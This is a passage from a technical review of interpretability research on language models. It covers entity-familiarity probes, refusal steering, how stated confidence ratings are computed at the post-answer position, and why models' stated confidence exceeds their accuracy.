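Later experiments confirm that models recognise names, but not that all models refuse by default. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families with questions about Polish people and cities. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the pre-answer position separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Of these four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. The other three each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented entities. Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time for cities, so its refusals also reflect particular caution about biographies.

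Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, the difference between its average activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. There were 42 athletes in each group. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about the obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and garbled the text instead.

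This result is stronger than the one in Gemma 2, because steering worked fully both ways. However, Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to construct it, and added it throughout the model's reply as well as at the prompt. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not whether the model's recognition of a name normally affects refusal through it.

Brzezinka also found a separate refusal direction in a later layer. Steering against it reduced the refusal rate for questions about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it did not make the model refuse questions about famous athletes. These results are consistent with the model first detecting familiarity and later determining whether to refuse.

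Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only in special circumstances, the reverse of Haiku. The model refused 147 of 784 factual questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, which seems to trigger the refusals. Kazei also searched the autoencoder for a feature marking confident wrong answers and found none. That is weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations, but the pattern of refusals is hard to reconcile with a general default of declining. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly. Such differences most likely come from post-training.

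The same experiments show that the number of refusals depends on how researchers count them. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and steered it towards refusal just before it replied. When the steering vector was slightly shorter than the residual stream vector, 97% of replies opened with typical refusal wording such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without steering had much the same effect. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could count some of these false starts as refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, the model Ferrando's team had used, Kazei found that moderate steering turned 30–40% of wrong answers into full refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. This confirms a causal effect, though a smaller one than the near-100% rate under heavy steering.

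Steering Qwen away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers. In those cases, the model had no knowledge it could have used to answer correctly.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

A circuit that suppresses refusal whenever it detects a familiar name will fail when the model knows the name but not the requested fact. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their less famous co-authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

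Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku refused to answer. The name "known answer" is misleading, because these features can be active when the model doesn't know the answer.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Before the models began answering, linear probes distinguished 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Each model then described each famous athlete five times. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of athletes described correctly all five times was 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. The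 grading was strict and counted some answers as wrong because a length limit had cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33, so the smallest model was still wrong about most of the athletes it recognised. The four models refused only twice across all 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

These errors can resemble real recall inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which they say leads to a right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born. They sorted the errors of Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated,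 meaning it relied on something the model had learned about that name. They classed the rest as unassociated.

Detectors using the Llama model's internal signals separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, where the lower end is close to guessing. When the researchers trained models to refuse one type of error while keeping their correct answers, the models learned to refuse 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. Associated errors resemble correct recall partly because the sorting selects errors that depend heavily on the name, but this sorting does not guarantee that detection and training will fail. Associated errors made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% on the least popular.

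*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions that offer a choice between a correct scientist and an incorrect one. In every model setting, errors were less common when the incorrect scientist was the more famous of the two. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the errors to a learned link between a person and a particular institution, award or field, which can override the condition stated in the question.

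### Familiarity and confidence in an answer

Recognising a name is different from being confident in an answer. Because attention is causal, the activations at a name cannot reflect the words that follow it. In "Michael Jordan's sport is" and "Michael Jordan's dentist is", the known-entity feature has the same value at "Jordan", although the model probably knows only one of the answers. The feature therefore cannot represent confidence in a particular answer, whether first-order or second-order.

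Familiarity can still help predict whether an answer will be right, because models tend to be more accurate about subjects that appear often in their training data. In the twelve-model study, Brzezinka found that the accuracy of Bielik-11B, the largest of the Polish models, rose from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of Wikipedia subjects to 68% for the most-viewed. The familiarity probe predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.76 and added information beyond page views. Comparing the meanings of five sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.81, but the difference could be due to chance. That comparison was much worse at telling real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against the probe's 0.93. Familiarity is therefore a better guide to whether a name appeared in the model's training data than to whether the model will answer correctly.

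By the end of the prompt, the model has also processed what the question asks, so it could form a more specific estimate. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature at that point in an earlier Gemma model that separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73 after excluding refusals. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. Because the feature is computed before the model answers, it would have the same value for two different answers sampled for the same question, so it could not show which was more likely to be right.

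## How a stated confidence rating is computed

A model states a confidence rating when someone asks how sure it is of an answer it has already given, whereas the familiarity and refusal signals of the previous section are available before it answers. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested two hypotheses about the source of this rating. The first, which they call just-in-time computation, is that the model works out its confidence only when prompted for it, by attending back to the question and answer. The second, cached retrieval, is that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

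### The test at the post-answer position

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Gemma answered each question in one run. In a second run, the prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer with one of the ten phrases that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also used, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase began with a different token, so the first token after "Confidence:" identified the rating. To calculate averages, the researchers converted each phrase to the middle of its probability range, which made "Highly likely" 0.85. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried information about correctness.

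The line break is the post-answer position, and because attention is causal, the later request cannot affect its activations. If Gemma computes its confidence only on request, the line break should have no special role, and the information for the rating would have to reach the rating position from the question and answer. If Gemma stores its confidence in advance, changing the activations at the line break should change the rating. The first run could not test this because its prompt put the confidence instructions at the start.

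Models can store information at punctuation marks as well as at line breaks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes models that summarise the sentiment of a passage at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. The models relied more on these summaries when irrelevant text followed. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect as patching the phrases before them when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

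As a control, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated their interventions at the next token, which can attend to the same question and answer. If disturbing any token near the answer were enough to disrupt the rating, the interventions should have the same effects there.

### Steering, patching, ablation and swaps

The steering vector was the difference between average activations on 25 questions that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added or subtracted it at one position and layer at a time. They used 200 questions for each layer and position, half rated high and half rated low.

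Steering changed the ratings most at layers 21–25 when applied at the post-answer position, and at layers 30–35 when applied at the rating position. It had no effect at the control position. The late peak at the rating position fits either hypothesis, since the rating has to be present there by the final layer. The earlier peak is harder to explain if Gemma computes confidence only on request. A change at the post-answer position can reach the rating only if later positions attend to it in a subsequent layer, so the decline after layer 25 suggests that they have picked up most of the information by then.

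For patching, the researchers took 200 questions with high ratings and hid the answer, which lowered Gemma's confidence. They then measured how far restoring a single activation brought the rating back:

recovery = (patched rating − damaged rating) ÷ (original rating − damaged rating)

At layer 25, where the effect was strongest, restoring the post-answer position recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control position. If hiding an answer had lowered a rating from 0.90 to 0.40, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.52. Restoring the rating position also recovered confidence, but at later layers. This result is less informative because restoring the final position at the last layer must bring back the original output, whatever the mechanism.

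Patching alone cannot show that the line break stores confidence, because the line break might store the answer, which later positions could evaluate when the model is asked for a rating. Steering is better evidence because the vector averages over 25 unrelated questions on each side, so it should contain little about any particular answer.

In the ablation experiment, the researchers replaced activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, and tested 400 other questions at each layer. Ablating either the post-answer or the rating position made Gemma favour its original rating less strongly and sometimes choose a different one, while ablating the control position had neither effect. The researchers argue that the average does not represent medium confidence, just as the average of the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" would not mean "mediocre". This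 is hard to reconcile with the steering experiment, which treats confidence as a direction, with the average of high and low in the middle. The ablation result doesn't depend on this argument, though, because the researchers measured whether the rating was disrupted, not which way it moved.

In the swap experiment, a more specific test, the researchers replaced the activation at one position in a recipient question with the corresponding activation from a donor question. Material from another question could disturb the rating for reasons unrelated to confidence, so they tested 400 high-confidence recipients and 400 low-confidence recipients twice each, once with high-confidence donors and once with low-confidence donors. They also matched donors and recipients on the length of the question and answer. Only 221 low-confidence questions were available, so some appeared more than once.

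At the post-answer position, swaps between high- and low-confidence questions moved the rating towards that of the donor question more than swaps within the same confidence level did. Swaps at the control position did not have this effect. As in the other experiments, swaps at the rating position took effect at later layers.

Interventions like these can give misleading results if they push a model into states that never occur naturally. To check for this, the researchers compared altered activations with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The patching, the ablation and the weaker steering stayed within the variation between ordinary questions, but the stronger steering did not, although the researchers report that all the changes did. At the post-answer position, the stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, while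 95% of natural pairs were above 0.998. However, it distorted the control position by nearly as much without affecting the ratings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the results.

### Blocking attention between positions

These interventions show that the post-answer position influences the rating, but not how information gets there or where it goes next. To trace the route, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues zeroed the attention from one position to another and counted how often Gemma's most likely rating changed.

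They started with the prompt that listed all ten phrases. Blocking the rating position's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control position. The model therefore does not seem to evaluate the answer by attending to it directly from the rating position. But blocking the rating position's attention to the post-answer position had no effect either, which appeared to contradict the earlier results.

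This is probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the line break from the rating position. Any of these tokens can attend to the line break and pass the information on, so cutting one direct connection leaves many indirect ones. Blocking larger sets of connections supported this explanation.

| Attention blocked in the long prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From all later tokens to the post-answer position | 20% |
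| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the post-answer position can still attend to it | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the post-answer position can still attend to it | 40% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the line break acts as a relay. Only 30% of ratings stayed the same when no token after the answer could attend to it, compared with 60% when the line break alone could. In the second case, everything later tokens received about the answer had to pass through the line break. But Gemma often gives the same rating without this relay. In the first row, 80% of ratings were unchanged even though the line break was cut off from everything after it, presumably because later tokens could still attend to the answer itself.

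To find the direct path, the researchers wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a confidence digit from 0 to 9, with few tokens between the line break and the rating position. The digits were still informative, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. This time they blocked attention in windows of 12 consecutive layers, using 500 questions.

Blocking attention from the post-answer position to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22–28. Blocking attention to only the answer's last token had nearly the same effect. Blocking attention from the rating position to the post-answer position changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. The control, again blocking the rating position's attention to the token after the line break, changed about 10%. Blocking the rating position's attention to the question and answer changed no more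 ratings than the control did.

The order of the layers suggests that the post-answer position gathers information from the answer tokens in the middle layers, and that the rating position retrieves it six to eight layers later. This fits the steering results, in which steering had the most effect at layers 21–25 for the line break and at layers 30–35 for the rating position.

Blocking the direct path changed 21% of ratings, but the control changed 10%, so the direct path accounts for only about 11 percentage points. Nearly four in five ratings stayed the same under the block, perhaps partly because each window left the other layers open. The researchers note that information could have moved between positions before the blocked layers, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. They found that the rating position doesn't read the question and answer directly, but tokens within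 the request could still do some of the evaluation and pass on the result. The relay experiment shows that these tokens often don't need to do this, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

### What the stored signal contains

If the post-answer position stored only a summary of the answer's log-probabilities, the rating would be a later report of the signal that produced the answer. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 questions to predict either whether the answer was correct or what rating Gemma gave. The probes could predict both from earlier layers at the post-answer position than at the rating position, as expected under cached retrieval.

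They then compared the activations with six measures of the answer's log-probability: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance across its tokens, and the values for the first and last tokens. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in ratings that a set of measurements predicts on questions held back from training. The minimum had the highest R² of the six, at 10.1%, followed by the mean at 8.4%. The maximum had an R² of only 2.5%. All six together explained 10.0%, so they largely duplicated one another. Activations at the post-answer position, at layer 40, explained a further 38% beyond the six measures.

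The mean log-probability explained only 4.9% of the variation in ratings that Gemma gave in the same run as its answers, even less than when it gave them in a separate run. Using separate runs was therefore probably not why log-probabilities predicted the ratings poorly. The same-run and separate-run ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so one set predicted only 40% of the variation in the other.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the stored signal reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than its log-probabilities do. However, Gemma's ratings were slightly worse than the mean log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

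The probes could also read ratings at the control position and at an earlier colon in the instructions, but steering at either position had no effect. Probing alone would have suggested that Gemma might store its confidence there. The information at these positions may be a copy that later positions don't use, or use too little for a change at one token to matter.

### The pre-answer position

The researchers also tested the colon after "Answer", where the final vector determines the probabilities of the first answer token. If the rating is a readout of the signal that selects the answer, interventions at this position should change the rating. Steering and ablation had no more effect there than at the control position. In the patching experiment, they hid the colon's activation as well as the answer. Some confidence returned when they restored the post-answer position, but not when they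 restored the colon.

The activations at the colon partly predicted the rating, with an R² of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the post-answer position. The 0.75 is much higher than the 38% in the earlier analysis, which measured only what the activations explained beyond the log-probabilities and used a different regression penalty. The signal at the colon seems to have little influence on the rating.

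This is limited evidence against a simple first-order account, because the model computes only the first answer token's probabilities at the colon. It computes the probabilities for each later token at the position of the token before it. The post-answer position gathers its information from these same answer tokens, so an intervention at the colon cannot show whether the rating draws on signals from later in the answer's generation.

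The result may also depend on the type of question. A multiple-choice prompt already contains every possible answer, so a model can start comparing them before it chooses one. With an open trivia question, the answer first appears after the colon.

### Other prompts and models

Gemma 3 27B gave similar results when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase. The researchers also repeated the patching, ablation and swaps on BigMath, a set of maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The post-answer position again mattered more than the control position. On MMLU, however, the swaps raised low ratings more than they lowered high ones, which may be because Gemma gave mostly high ratings on that test.

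Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, showed the same overall pattern on TriviaQA. Patching, ablation and swaps had effects comparable to those in Gemma. Steering was weaker, which may be partly because Qwen's ratings covered a narrower range. The researchers had to compare questions rated "Likely" with questions rated "Unlikely", whereas with Gemma they could compare questions from both ends of the scale.

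The third model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers included this reasoning in the second prompt and treated the line break after the whole response as the post-answer position. To damage the run for patching, they hid the question, the reasoning and the answer. Restoring the post-answer position brought back a substantial part of the rating, while restoring the control position did not. Swaps also changed ratings, again mainly by raising low ones. There was little room to raise the rest because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

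In Magistral, ablating the line break after the answer had no more effect on the ratings than ablating the control position, although ablating the rating position did disrupt them. The probes suggest that this is because confidence information was also available earlier. Confidence became more readable over the course of the reasoning, and by the last reasoning token it was about as readable as at the line break. The reasoning often states the answer before the model formally gives it, so an evaluation can begin there. Removing one copy of the information does little when others remain, which is the kind of backup that Heimersheim and Nanda warned about. The result still means that the line break isn't necessary for the rating in Magistral, though it can supply it.

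In all of these experiments, the model read its answer in a prompt before rating it, rather than rating it directly after generating it. The computations may be similar in both cases, but the ratings can differ. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answers either as the model's own turn in a conversation or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared in the model's own turn, Gemma 3 27B's ratings on MMLU were 32 percentage points higher if it gave percentages and 20 points higher if it chose phrases. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues told the model that the answer was its own but put it in the prompt, so their set-up falls between the two. They did not test small wording changes, or instructions to respond confidently or uncertainly. Such instructions might alter the stored signal or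 only the way the model turns it into a rating.

### First-order or second-order

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret the stored signal as second-order confidence. The line break after the answer is a plausible place for this, since Fleming and Daw suggest that second-order computation can arise whenever the states behind a decision and those behind confidence are separate in space or time. But a separate position doesn't guarantee separate evidence, and without separate evidence Fleming and Daw's model reduces to the first-order case.

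The activations explain a further 38% of the variation in the rating beyond what the log-probability measures do, which is the main evidence that the rating draws on something separate from the signal that produced the answer. But the log-probability measures capture that signal only partly. They cover the tokens the model chose but not the alternatives it nearly chose, and they can be low because the model splits probability between several phrasings of the same answer. A rating based on the total probability of all the phrasings would still be first-order, yet these six measures could leave much of its variation unexplained.

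Some of the 38% may also be unrelated to the particular answer. Activations at the line break can reflect the topic, the difficulty of the question or the familiarity of a name, all of which can help predict a rating. The attention experiments show that the answer does matter, since hiding it from later tokens changed 70% of ratings. To show that the model judges how well the answer fits, researchers would need to vary the answer to the same question and see whether the rating follows the answer's quality.

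Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did something similar with much smaller models in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They looked for components that raise confidence ratings when the model is wrong, and found a small group of MLPs and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, that write to the rating position. In Qwen2.5-3B, they then replaced the model's wrong answers with other answers and measured how its preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They calculated this preference as the difference between the average logits for high and low ratings.

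| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the correct answer | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 |

The model became much less confident in every case, and replacing its answer with the correct one had about the same effect as replacing it with an unrelated one. These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) make a related criticism in *ADVICE*, arguing that models are overconfident largely because their ratings don't account for the answer they gave.

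Zhao and colleagues' result may not generalise far. They selected questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and excluded those on which it raised confidence. When they analysed the excluded group, they found a different set of components that included none of the original top ten. Their findings are also compatible with cached retrieval. A model could store a useful evaluation at the line break, while components at the rating position add a tendency towards high ratings that has little to do with that evaluation.

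The partial effects in Gemma leave room for such additional influences. Restoring the post-answer position recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, and cutting it off from all later tokens changed only a fifth of the ratings. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the methods, since patching restored one activation at one layer and left everything around it damaged. Some of it reflects sharing between positions. In a follow-up on error detection, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ablated the post-answer position and the last answer token together and found that they share the signal.

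Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway in the settings they studied, but not the only one, and they have not identified the attention heads that perform it. There is good evidence that a usable confidence signal exists before the request, because five kinds of intervention point to the same position and the control position repeatedly shows no effect. It is plausible, but much less certain, that the signal comes from a second, partly independent evaluation of the answer. It is also unclear what the signal represents, since Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

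## Why stated confidence exceeds accuracy

Models usually state confidence ratings that are too high. The main instruction-tuned models tested in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) got 16–29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25–60 points higher than their average token probability, a measure of confidence taken from their output distributions.

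Inflated ratings also do little to distinguish one answer from another. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. When the same models could skip questions, and gained one point for a right answer but lost two for a wrong one, they skipped 27% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.

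### How widespread the gap is

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. Each model answered a question and rated its answer from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers compared this rating with the log-probability confidence. The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. From one question to the next, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one measure predicts less than 2% of the variation in the other.

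Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave less well-calibrated confidence ratings than base models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191. The instruction-tuned models' ratings and token probabilities both tended to cluster near the top of the scale. The researchers did not test which part of training causes this.

Irrelevant remarks also raised the ratings. In three base models, the average rating rose from 8.43 out of 10 to 8.81 when the prompt opened with praise, to 8.65 when it opened with an irrelevant remark, and even to 8.61 when it opened with criticism of the model's earlier answers. In each case, the ratings became less closely related to the log-probabilities. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their output probabilities had no significant effect.

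Models can also understate their internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares how decisive a model's wording is with estimates of its internal confidence. By two of these estimates, the models understated their confidence more often than they overstated it. This is consistent with the other results, because a model can understate its internal confidence and still be more confident than its accuracy justifies.

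### Components that raise the rating

To find the components mentioned in the previous section that raise ratings, Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions from MMLU and from PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short facts. After answering each question, the model rated its answer from 0 to 99.

With a hundred possible ratings, there is no single token to trace, so the researchers traced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They measured it with the target-set logit difference, which is the average logit of six ratings from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six ratings from 0 to 30, using the first token of each number. This difference was about 10 for Qwen on the PopQA questions they analysed. On PopQA, changes in the difference had a correlation with changes in the rating itself of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

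For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that was identical except that it contained the correct answer. They kept the questions where this substitution sharply lowered the logit difference, and looked for the connections between components that accounted for the drop. Patching could test these connections one at a time, but Qwen has 527,743 of them and Llama has 693,267. They used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which scores a connection from component A to component B as

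score = change in A's output between the two prompts × average sensitivity of the logit difference to B's input

The sensitivity is a gradient, which measures how much the logit difference changes for a small change in B's input. A gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose A's output is 0 with the correct answer and 4 with the wrong one, and the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit until the output reaches 2, then stays flat. At 4, the gradient is zero and the connection looks irrelevant, although it has raised the logit difference by 4. The average gradient from 0 to 4 is 1, which gives the right score of 4. Zhao and colleagues approximated this average with five points. To rank the components, they summed the scores of each one's connections and averaged the sums over all the questions.

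In Qwen, eight components were in the top ten on all three datasets: seven MLPs between layers 24 and 35, and one attention head in layer 24. Llama had seven: attention heads in layers 13 and 14, and the MLPs in layers 0, 14, 23, 25 and 27. Any two datasets shared at least eight of the top ten, which the paper reports as at least 80% overlap. Rewording the request for a rating changed the list more than changing the dataset did. With one rewording, only six of Qwen's original top ten remained.

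Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the logit difference on PopQA and NQOpen. The researchers also tested the top components one at a time, replacing each one's output at the rating position with its output from the correct-answer prompt. The MLP in layer 30 had the largest effect in Qwen, and the head in layer 14 had the largest in Llama. Several of Llama's early MLPs had no effect, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that these MLPs only pass information along. But the test changed outputs only at the rating position, so it would also miss an early MLP that matters at the answer tokens.

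Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components together and measured calibration on the full datasets, including questions the models had answered correctly. In one intervention, they replaced the components' outputs at the rating position with averages from the correct-answer prompts. In the other, they steered by subtracting a fraction of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. A fraction of 0.5 or 0.6 usually worked best.

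| Model and dataset | Original ECE | ECE after ablation | ECE after best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These results are good evidence that the components contribute to inflated ratings, but Platt scaling corrected the ratings better than steering did. Platt scaling uses labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve from ratings to accuracy, and it achieved a lower ECE than the best steering in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons.

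Both models have only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers again traced the mechanism mostly to middle and late MLPs, and steering reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. The mechanism is therefore less likely to be specific to the smallest models, but results from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family are weak evidence about much larger ones.

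### Separate directions for accuracy and rating

If ratings reflected how likely the model was to be right, they should depend on the same components that retrieve the answer. Zhao and colleagues traced factual retrieval in Qwen on the same questions and found that only about three of the top ten components for retrieval were also in the top ten for ratings. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a similar separation in the residual stream by testing whether information about accuracy and the rating lies along the same direction.

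They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, using three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a solution, the second only for a rating of how likely the model was to solve the problem, and the third for both. The ratings in this study are therefore forecasts that a model makes before it answers, unlike those in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

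Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt. The first predicted the model's accuracy on each question, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. In the base version of Qwen, it reached an R² of up to 0.55 on test questions. The second predicted the model's confidence rating, with an R² of up to 0.85. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar report that this separation holds across all three models and four datasets, although the layer-by-layer results they show are for the base version of Qwen.

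A low cosine similarity does not by itself show that two probes detect different information. Random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular, and a model could store the same information in several places, so that two probes detect it along different directions. To address this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for the rating. Removing all ten accuracy directions left 96–99% of the rating probe's R², and removing the rating directions left 72–96% of the accuracy probe's R². The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variation in the other.

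The rating direction also affects the confidence the model states. To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar added eleven different notes to the rating prompt, some encouraging caution and others confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%, then averaged the results over questions. Steering Llama with this vector on MATH moved its average rating from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A vector built from MATH also shifted ratings on the other datasets, though only weakly in Qwen, and vectors from base models shifted ratings in their instruction-tuned versions.

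Comparing activations for the same question controls for topic and difficulty but not for the notes, because the high and low ratings come from differently worded prompts. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound cautious or confident rather than the model's own estimate.

### A two-dimensional picture

In a hypothetical model, the activations consist of just two numbers, x and y. The model is more likely to be right when x is higher, and it rates its confidence higher when y is higher. For one question, x and y are both 0.9. For another, x is 0.2 and y is 0.9. The model rates its confidence at 90% for both, although it is much less likely to get the second one right. A probe that reads x can tell the questions apart, and steering y down on the second question can lower the rating to 20% without changing x.

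The ratings are poor because the points are spread out from west to east but bunched together in the north. Perpendicular axes don't cause this error by themselves. If every point were on the diagonal, with equal east and north coordinates, the axes would still be perpendicular, but every rating would match the model's accuracy. The small amount of variation that the two sets of directions share is therefore more important evidence than the angle between them.

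The components that Zhao and colleagues found may help keep stated confidence high. They are insensitive to whether the answer is correct, which fits Kumaran's view that ratings reflect commitment. However, neither team tested whether these components write along the direction that Miao and Ungar found. Similarly, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that when a model reasoned from corrupted input, probes could detect the corruption, but the model's stated confidence depended on whether the output looked plausible.

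It is less clear what Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe measures. It reads activations from before the model answers, so it may mostly detect which questions are hard. Ghosh and colleagues trained similar probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the early-layer probes usually did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question, though later-layer probes did better. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked a fixed probe's reading through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the reading moved with the answer the model kept. Information about a question's difficulty or about which answer the model kept could still help correct a confidence rating, but neither would show that the model has evaluated its answer.

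### Solving and rating in one response

Miao and Ungar also compared accuracy and rating directions calculated more simply, by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. When the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the two directions were partly aligned by this measure, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to rate its chances and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions pointed partly away from each other.

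They call this the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that the model mistakes the effort it puts into a hard problem for a sign that it will succeed. But the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning that could affect them. The result shows that asking for both tasks changes the activations, but the experiment didn't test whether working through a problem distorts a later rating.

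With the combined prompt, the model gave its solution and its rating in the same response, and steering the rating more strongly made the solutions less accurate. Miao and Ungar therefore corrected the ratings in a separate run.

Their correction uses the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each question. They first rescale the probe's predictions to match accuracy on held-out questions. They then steer the model at 41 strengths, from −2 to 2, and record the average rating at each. If the probe predicts 30% accuracy for a new question, they choose the strength that gives an average rating of 30%. The final rating is the average of 50 samples.

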